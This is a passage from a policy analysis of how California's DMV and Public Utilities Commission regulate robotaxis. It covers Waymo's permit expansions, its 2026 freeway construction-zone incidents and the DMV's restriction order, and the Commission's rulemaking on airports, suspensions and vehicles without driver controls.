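| November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 (staff) | More of the Bay Area and the Los Angeles area, Sacramento, San Diego, a new vehicle | 2 |

The commissioners upheld the staff's decision in 2024, but they voted on it only because several protesters had asked for a review. Staff took 42 days to process the 2024 letter, 54 for the 2025 letter and 198 for the 2026 letter.

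Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024) reported that the March 2024 approval covered freeways from San Francisco south through Sunnyvale and in parts of Los Angeles County. Until then, Waymo had tested its cars on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver. The company gave no starting date for freeway trips and did not offer them in Los Angeles until November 2025.

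Waymo also needs an airport's permission to operate there. The San José and San Francisco airports agreed in September 2025 to let Waymo in, at first for testing. By that month, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

Waymo therefore expanded in steps, and on freeways it moved much more slowly than the Commission required. But Waymo chose the steps itself, and the Commission made none of the three expansions depend on how often the cars had stalled or got in the way in the area they already served.

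### The papers for the 2026 enlargement

For Waymo's most recent expansion, the DMV amended the company's deployment permit on November 21, 2025, to cover the larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, which Waymo had previously called the Zeekr. The DMV's stricter 2026 rules took effect five months later.

Waymo hoped to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to a statement quoted by CBS News. It filed its advice letter with the Commission on January 28, almost ten weeks after the DMV's approval. In 2024 and 2025 it had filed within nine days of approval.

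San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee protested in February, and Waymo replied a week after the deadline for protests. On May 1 staff asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions, such as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and how it keeps children from riding alone.

Waymo answered on May 15. It said that account holders in California must be at least 18, that it has ways to detect a child riding alone and intervene, and that it enforces its terms of service. On disruptions, it described its incident teams, changes to operations and messages to riders. Staff gave the public ten days to comment on these answers, and nobody protested.

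Staff also reviewed how Waymo had adapted its safety plan to the Ojai, along with some new features. Riders can now use a prompt on the car's screen to signal that they urgently need help. If a trip is interrupted, support staff can arrange for another Waymo to finish it.

In its letter approving the expansion, the CPUC explained that staff could consider only whether the updated plan met the Deployment Decision's requirements. Their review did not cover how well the cars would drive in San Diego or Sacramento.

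Staff announced the final comment period on May 18, the same day that Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The period closed on May 28, before Waymo filed a federal recall report on the problem in June. When staff approved the expansion in August, their letter did not mention construction zones. They did not have to address the issue, because the Commission leaves driving to the DMV. But the Commission is responsible for passenger safety, and a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed also endangers its passengers.

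### The construction zones and the recall

Roadworks can close a freeway lane that was open a few hours earlier. A self-driving car's map may not show the change, so the car has to recognize the cones, signs and flashing arrows itself, and at 65 miles per hour it has little time to do so. The DMV's rules partly address this by requiring companies to certify that they have a process for continually updating their maps.

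After the incidents of May 18, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the recall report described more than a dozen cases of Waymo cars entering closed freeway work zones. A single badly marked closure is unlikely to explain that many cases.

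Waymo resumed freeway service in late July, after about two months. It said it had updated its software and made other improvements.

The DMV later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18. Public accounts do not specify those restrictions and describe the May pause as Waymo's own decision. It is therefore unclear whether the DMV approved the July return to freeways or Waymo decided by itself that it was ready.

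The DMV had good reason to examine the return closely. Its rules require a company that files a safety defect report with NHTSA to send the DMV a copy the same day, so the agency should have known about the earlier incursions well before the cars went back.

### Burlingame and Interstate 280

On November 5, a little over three months after the return, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo said that the cars didn't hit anything and that nobody was hurt.

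The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them, often so someone can clear a hazard ahead. Potter, who gives the dates of both incidents, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

San Francisco warned in 2023, when discussing Cruise, that cars running the same software would share the same weaknesses. The Burlingame closure, which three Waymos entered, is a good example. The most likely explanation is that the software misread the closure each time, and other Waymos on that road might well have done the same.

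At Burlingame the cars entered a closed section of road, whereas on Interstate 280 the road was open and the car had to recognize that the patrol cars ahead were controlling traffic. Better detection of cones and barriers alone would not have helped in the second case.

### The order of November 11

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, six days after the Burlingame incident. The order became public on November 17. In a statement to KQED, quoted in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working.

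The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, so Waymo may not carry passengers or run driverless tests on any California freeway. As in Cruise's case, restricting both permits prevents the company from continuing the same driving as a test.

Waymo's service on surface streets continues, though some trips will take longer. The company says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. These tests let Waymo try a new fix around real roadworks with someone ready to take over.

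To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). This requirement covers much more than the fault behind the June recall. The DMV will review the evidence and can keep the restriction in place if it finds remaining problems.

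Waymo also paused its freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no power, while it reviewed its performance. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Because the pause in the other states was voluntary, California's order does not prevent Waymo from resuming in Phoenix before the DMV is satisfied.

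As of November 18, the restriction was still in force and the DMV had given no timeline for lifting it. Waymo said it was working with state officials to resume freeway service and was still making more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

### The DMV's power to restrict a permit

Before April 2026, the DMV had fewer options under its rules. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the version in force in December 2024, provided for suspending or revoking a deployment permit. The DMV needed the company's consent for anything milder, such as the cut to Cruise's fleet in August 2023.

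The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit when a problem does not call for a full suspension. The California DMV lists four kinds of restriction:

- a smaller daily fleet, in all or part of the ODD;
- a smaller ODD, for example by area, type of road or weather;
- shorter hours;
- a test driver or other support staff in the car.

The list is not exhaustive, and the DMV's announcement of the rules also mentions speed limits.

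For most violations, the DMV has to give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit. It can act immediately on a shorter list of grounds, including misrepresenting safety information, an open federal recall of the driving system, and a finding that the company's deployment "poses an imminent hazard". The company can ask for a hearing, but that does not suspend an immediate restriction. The director of the DMV, or a DMV employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing.

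The November order almost certainly rests on this power. Press accounts do not cite a section of the rules, but the DMV used the phrase "imminent hazard" from the rules and restricted a type of road, which is one of the restrictions the rules give as examples. The terms for ending the restriction also match the rules, under which a company submits data describing how it has fixed the problem and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

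The section of the rules on immediate restrictions to a deployment permit refers to hazards from "autonomous vehicle testing", although a deployed robotaxi is no longer in testing. If Waymo challenged the order, the DMV could rely more safely on the next section, which covers hazards from deployment.

The DMV can now also cap fleet sizes, which the Commission refused to do in 2023. The DMV can impose a cap only in response to a problem, whereas San Francisco wanted one from the start.

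### A restriction that fits the danger

The best argument for the order is that it addresses the most dangerous part of Waymo's service while allowing the part with the strongest safety evidence to continue. Waymo's low injury-crash rate was measured only on surface streets. Banning its cars there too would have ended a service that probably injures fewer people than the drivers it replaces.

A car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, so the same error is far more likely to kill a road worker on a freeway than on a city street.

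The narrower power probably also helped the DMV act sooner. Under the old rules, it could only have stopped all of Waymo's driverless service in California or asked the company to cooperate. An agency is likely to hesitate to cut off that many passengers over incidents in which nobody was hurt. The DMV took six days in this case and 22 after Cruise's crash, but the difference is partly due to the evidence available. Highway patrol officers had witnessed the incident on Interstate 280 themselves, while Cruise held the data that explained what its car had done.

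A company may also be more open about its faults if admitting one risks its access to a type of road rather than its entire business. This is plausible but unproven, because the DMV has not used the power long enough to show how companies respond.

Freeways may not be the cause of the problem. The incidents of November 2026 closely resemble those San Francisco reported in 2023, which involved Waymo cars in construction zones and cars that ignored people directing traffic. Waymo's software has changed a great deal since then, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the same fault persisted. But it does make it harder to accept that the freeway episodes were "largely isolated incidents", as the company described them in a statement quoted by Potter.

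eWeek also lists flooded roads, school buses and the San Francisco blackout among the situations that Waymo's cars have handled badly. In several of these cases, a driver has to notice that the usual rules of the road have changed for a while. The freeway restriction limits how much harm such an error can do, but it does not correct the error on city streets, where roadworks are common and some crews work close to traffic. The DMV would have had a stronger case for stopping at the freeways if it had also explained why it considered Waymo's handling of city roadworks safe enough.

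### Whether Waymo returned to freeways too soon

The case against the July return is fairly strong. Waymo had identified the problem, recalled its cars and changed its software, and about 14 weeks later its cars entered another closure. Either the DMV accepted a fix that did not work well enough, or nobody outside Waymo had to accept it. Both possibilities reflect badly on the state's supervision, because new rules that took effect 20 days before the May incidents had given the DMV the power to restrict freeway driving. The DMV could also have immediately suspended the recalled cars while the recall was open.

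Waymo could reply that the fix may have helped a great deal without being perfect. If its cars passed thousands of closures between July and November and entered only one, they may have been much safer than in the spring. Nobody has published how many closures they passed before or after the update, so outsiders cannot check this. The DMV needs that number more than the total mileage, because most freeway miles have no roadworks and can't be used to judge how a car handles them.

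Even a perfect test record would leave some doubt. If the next version of the software drove past 300 closures without entering any, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A fleet that passed 100 closures a day could still enter one every day. To rule out rates above 0.1 percent, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure. It can reach that number faster in simulation and on closed tracks, but those tests are informative only if the closures are as varied as real ones, and the failures after July suggest that its earlier tests missed something.

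Los Angeles wanted Waymo to complete a new 30-day period of driving before first moving onto freeways. This might not have exposed the construction-zone fault, but it would have treated freeways as a new kind of driving. The 2024 approval instead added freeways in the same step as more of the Peninsula and Los Angeles.

The DMV could lift the ban in stages, and most of the restrictions in its rules could serve as those stages. It could first let Waymo carry passengers on freeways with a test driver in the car, then allow driverless trips at hours when few crews are working, and open the remaining hours after the cars had passed enough closures safely. The rules do not require a staged return, and the DMV has not said publicly whether it will use one.

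## What later applicants face

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California today faces stricter DMV requirements than Cruise and Waymo did, because the 2026 rules require a minimum test mileage and a safety case. The Commission's requirements have changed less. Its 2020 Deployment Decision still governs charging fares, and the Commission interprets that decision much as it did when it approved Cruise and Waymo.

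### How a permit becomes a precedent

A Commission resolution decides only one company's request. Cruise's 2022 permit gave nobody else a right to carry passengers, and its narrow terms did not become standard, since a year later the Commission let Waymo start with the whole city at all hours. Later applicants do, however, inherit the interpretation of the Deployment Decision that the Commission used to reach its result.

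The best example is Cruise's own permit, Resolution TL-19137. Over Cruise's objection, the commissioners used it to specify which changes to a service require a new Passenger Safety Plan. In the draft Track 1A decision, the CPUC cites that resolution and the Deployment Decision as the reason any company that charges for driverless rides must file a Tier 2 letter before it expands. Staff applied the resolution to Waymo's latest expansion, which CPUC (2026) approved that August, after Cruise had left the business.

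The August 2023 resolutions work the same way. In them, the Commission interpreted the Deployment Decision as leaving regulation of the cars' driving to the DMV and containing no plan for staged growth. An appeals court later upheld Waymo's permit. A city that wants a new applicant to start small therefore has to argue against both the Commission's settled interpretation and a court ruling. It would do better to seek a change to the Deployment Decision itself, because that interpretation matters only while the current text is in force.

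### Zoox and Tesla

The table shows what the Commission allowed Waymo and three later entrants to do in 2026.

| Company | Commission permission | Driverless rides | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | All four self-driving programs | Yes | Yes |
| Zoox | Drivered Pilot and Driverless Pilot | Yes | No |
| Nuro | Drivered Pilot | No | No |
| Tesla | Ordinary charter-party permit | No | Yes, with a human driver |

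Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox and the Chinese company WeRide each hold both pilot permits, according to *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese portal Sina. That is a weak source, but the Commission's draft also refers to Zoox's pilot permit.

Before August 2023, Waymo was in a similar position, giving free driverless rides while it waited for permission to charge. Zoox still has to take the same steps: a DMV deployment permit, 30 days of driving under it, a Tier 3 letter and a vote of the commissioners. If it asks to serve a whole city at all hours from the first day, it can point out that the Commission let Waymo do so.

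Zoox has to show the DMV a federal exemption that a company using ordinary cars does not need, because Zoox's car is purpose-built. The Commission defines purpose-built cars as ones that do not comply with certain federal standards for equipment such as steering wheels, pedals and mirrors.

Tesla instead sells rides in the Bay Area with a human safety driver in each car. 驾驶美学 notes that Tesla is not on the Commission's list of companies with self-driving permits. It relies on the kind of charter-party permit that a limousine company holds. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), another AI-generated article on Sina, reports that Tesla won permission to serve San José's airport on that basis in October 2025.

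Because California does not count driver assistance as self-driving, Tesla needs no Passenger Safety Plan for these rides and does not file the reports that the Commission collects from robotaxi companies. Cruise and Waymo could not charge for rides with safety drivers until February 2022. A company can start charging sooner if its system is legally driver assistance, though passengers might notice little difference.

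The distinction is reasonable as long as the driver is paying attention, but the Commission has not assumed that drivers always will. In its 2025 draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, which proposed the current proceeding, it asked whether carriers should have to train drivers to use such systems, tell passengers about them, get passengers' consent or buy more insurance.

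Tesla's present service brings it little closer to a driverless permit. Miles driven with driver assistance probably do not count toward the DMV's testing requirements, which concern cars in self-driving mode. To charge for rides with nobody at the wheel, Tesla needs the same DMV deployment permit and Commission vote as Zoox.

Tesla has advanced faster in Nevada. On August 20, 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority voted unanimously to let it sell fully driverless rides in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) gives Tesla's limit as 5,000 cars in the first 12 months. Waymo and another company, Aviari, may each run up to 1,000. The limits are high, but they show that a regulator of passenger service can cap the size of a fleet, which California's Commission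 has declined to do.

### The rulemaking that began in 2025

The Commission opened its current rulemaking on robotaxis, R.25-08-013, on August 28, 2025. On the same day, it closed the older proceeding that had produced the Deployment Decision, according to CPUC (2025). In 2020, it had planned to revise its rules once companies supplied data from real service. Commissioner Matthew Baker leads the new proceeding with Judge Robert Mason, who handled the penalty against Cruise.

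Baker's Track 1A draft of September 4, 2026, covers permit administration, airports and new kinds of vehicle. The commissioners could have voted on it as early as October 8. On December 3 they voted 5–0 to open airports to more robotaxi services, according to *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) and 驾驶美学, which gives the date. They were almost certainly voting on a revised version of Baker's draft, since the draft contained an airport rule. Press accounts focus on airports and do not establish whether the commissioners kept the draft's other provisions, so those are best treated as proposals.

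### Returning after a suspension

The Commission suspends a company automatically when the DMV suspends or revokes its permit, but its rules for the company's return are inconsistent. Under the 2018 pilot decision, after the DMV restores the permit, the Commission must still decide for itself whether service can safely resume. The Deployment Decision only rules out a return before the DMV has acted, and does not specify who decides afterward. A company that gives free rides could therefore face a stricter review than one that charges. Cruise never completed a return under these rules, because it closed its robotaxi business without resuming driverless service.

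The parties to the rulemaking disagreed mainly about how much Commission staff should be able to decide without a vote.

| Party | Who would decide | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Staff, in all four programs | The company shows it has resolved the specific problem; commissioners may take unusual cases that did not begin with the DMV |
| Zoox | Staff for pilots and isolated incidents; commissioners for systemic problems in paid service | The company describes its fix; a driverless company with fares also updates its safety plan if passengers were at risk |
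| Volkswagen | Staff, by acknowledging the filing | The company shows the DMV's approval and updates its safety plan |
| SFMTA and San Francisco's airport | Commissioners, in most cases | Staff may restore only a Drivered Pilot permit, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading statements |

Cruise's case shows a serious flaw in the rule Zoox proposed for future suspensions. Zoox wanted a suspended pilot permit to return automatically, once the DMV had acted, if the suspension had nothing to do with passenger safety. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was empty, so on a literal reading of the proposal, Cruise could have resumed free driverless rides without any review by the Commission.

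The California Airports Council, by contrast, wanted the Commission to refuse reinstatement whenever a suspension involved claims that the company had misled customers or the agency. That rule would have kept Cruise out, but it could also permanently bar a company over an unproven allegation. SFMTA's proposal is better on this point because it would send such cases to the commissioners without deciding them in advance.

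Baker's answer is closest to Waymo's. After the DMV restores a permit, the company would send Commission staff proof of the restoration and enough information to show that it had resolved the condition behind the suspension. Staff could then restore the Commission's authorization themselves. If the fix materially changed a Driverless Deployment company's safety plan, the company would also file a Tier 2 letter, which the public can protest.

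Staff could refer a case to the commissioners if it involved a new policy or legal issue, an unresolved dispute about important facts, or another matter that called for the Commission's discretion. The dispute over whether Cruise had played the full video for the DMV would probably qualify, but the draft does not require staff to refer it. The draft is also slightly inconsistent because one of its legal conclusions covers only the pilots and Drivered Deployment, while its order applies to every program.

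Baker wrote the draft two months before the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, and it covers only suspended permits, not the DMV's newer power to restrict part of a permit. If the DMV lets Waymo back onto freeways, the Commission may have to decide whether that counts as an expansion, which needs a Tier 2 letter, or as a return to what it has already approved.

### New roads and new areas

In 2018 the Commission began requiring 30 days of driving so that a fleet would have some experience on the state's roads before it carried passengers. It has not asked companies to attest to another 30 days when their operational design domain (ODD) grows, and Waymo did not have to when it added Los Angeles.

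Los Angeles and SFCTA asked for new attestations before some expansions, but Baker sided with Waymo and Zoox, which opposed the request. The attestations would have added relatively little testing, because the Deployment Decision requires only one representative car to drive during the 30-day period. A car driving 100 miles a day would cover 3,000 miles in that time. The DMV now requires 25,000 miles of testing before it enlarges a light vehicle's ODD, so the DMV's rule is the stronger safeguard for later applicants.

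The parties also disagreed about publishing ODDs. Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen, Tesla and a carmakers' association argued that the Commission could rely on the DMV's information, and Tesla added that an ODD contains trade secrets. Baker proposed publishing only the map, cities, hours, road types, weather conditions and speeds, not the underlying technical detail. Companies would have one business day to report a change. Tesla's trade-secret objection is weak against such a short list, because the DMV already posts much of this information for driverless cars.

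The disclosure rule would not apply to the Drivered Pilot, since the DMV lets companies test with a safety driver anywhere in the state.

### Airports

Until December 2026, a company in the Driverless Pilot could not serve airports. Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and Lyft asked the Commission to lift the ban where an airport agreed. Baker accepted this in his September draft, with conditions. A pilot company would have to show the airport's written permission and a DMV-approved ODD that covered the airport, explain in its safety plan how it would handle risks to passengers there, and wait for written approval from Commission staff.

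The commissioners adopted a looser rule, which Hale reports dropped the Commission's own approval step. According to 洗车日, a company now needs the right self-driving permit and the airport's consent, and then notifies the Commission by email. Zoox can therefore offer free driverless rides at any airport that consents. The public probably lost little protection, because the draft required staff to approve any complete submission. Staff could have caught a missing document, but they could not have refused service at an airport they thought unsuitable.

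The airport's consent matters much more, and San Francisco International Airport has used it to set terms. Waymo's passengers there have to take the airport's train to the rental car center, where the cars stop at the ground-floor curb. Airport managers can keep robotaxis away from crowded terminals without judging how well the cars drive.

San Francisco owns the airport, which gives it a power there that it lacks on its streets. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes how ride-hail workers and local officials have asked the Commission to put local leaders in charge of driverless cars more generally. The airport arrangement is only a partial model for this broader local control, because an airport is a single site with one manager.

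### Cars without driver controls

The Commission's charter-party rules, which it wrote for limousines and similar vehicles, require a 19-point inspection that includes the windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors, front seat adjustment and speedometer. Zoox's car has none of these, so Zoox had to ask for an exemption from those checks.

Such exemptions were awkward to obtain and keep. In the pilots, staff could grant an exemption for 12 months and renew it once, but many pilots last longer than two years. In the paid programs, only the commissioners could grant one. Zoox's car has no wipers, so if the company had applied to charge fares under those rules, it would have needed a Commission order exempting it from the wiper inspection.

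Baker proposed that the inspection cover only equipment the car has, unless state or federal law requires the missing item. Zoox would then need no exemption for these parts. Staff could decide, without a vote, on the other exemptions that companies have received, such as permission to use cars their parent company owns. Each exemption would last as long as the company kept its authorization and the facts behind the exemption did not change.

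Baker supported the general rule here by citing a resolution on a narrower matter. In Resolution TL-19136, the Commission had found no compelling reason to review exemptions more often in the pilots than in the paid programs. Waymo suggested that companies notify the Commission when the facts change, but Baker preferred Zoox's suggestion that they apply for a new exemption.

Zoox, Waymo and Volkswagen opposed any new rules on telling passengers about purpose-built cars and getting their consent. Tesla accepted advance notice but not mandatory consent. Baker put off larger changes because there is little data yet on how such cars affect passengers. For any new vehicle model, he would require proof of DMV authorization and an updated notice and consent plan. A driverless service would also have to update its safety plan, as Waymo did for the Ojai.

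None of this covers how to move a stalled car that has no steering wheel. For people on a bus stuck behind the car, moving it matters more than whether its passenger saw a photograph of it before booking. The DMV's rules on emergency access cover the problem, and from 2028 so will SB 1246's requirement to send a technician.

### Questions still before the Commission

In the rulemaking, regulators have not yet decided who is responsible when several companies provide one ride. Cruise and Waymo each ran their own fleets, so regulators knew whom to ask after a crash. Nuro, by contrast, plans to put its driving system in Lucid cars that passengers book through Uber. It runs nearly 100 Lucid cars for engineering tests and is one of five companies with both the DMV's driverless testing permit and a Drivered Pilot permit, according to Future Transport-News.

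The Commission has asked whether a partner such as Uber should report the data that its robotaxi rules require. It has also asked what should happen in an emergency if the passenger contacts the partner's support staff instead of the company running the car. Cruise's staff failed to give regulators a consistent account of a crash even though they all worked for one company. When two companies are involved, it is more important to have a rule that states which one must report, and by when.

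Using privately owned cars would complicate this further. The Commission cites Tesla's "Robotaxi" proposal as a service that might do so. The Commission's current driverless permits are designed for carriers that own and operate their fleets, and the DMV issues its permits to manufacturers. The Commission has asked whether private cars need a separate permit and stricter inspection of parts such as sensors, which a fleet operator's staff would otherwise maintain.

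The next decision concerns children riding alone. Robotaxis may not carry unaccompanied minors, although some parents have sent their children in them anyway. The Commission already has rules for minors who ride alone with services such as Uber, including live trip tracking for parents and background checks on drivers. It has suggested adapting many of those rules to robotaxis, which have no driver to check or to notice if a child gets out at the wrong place.
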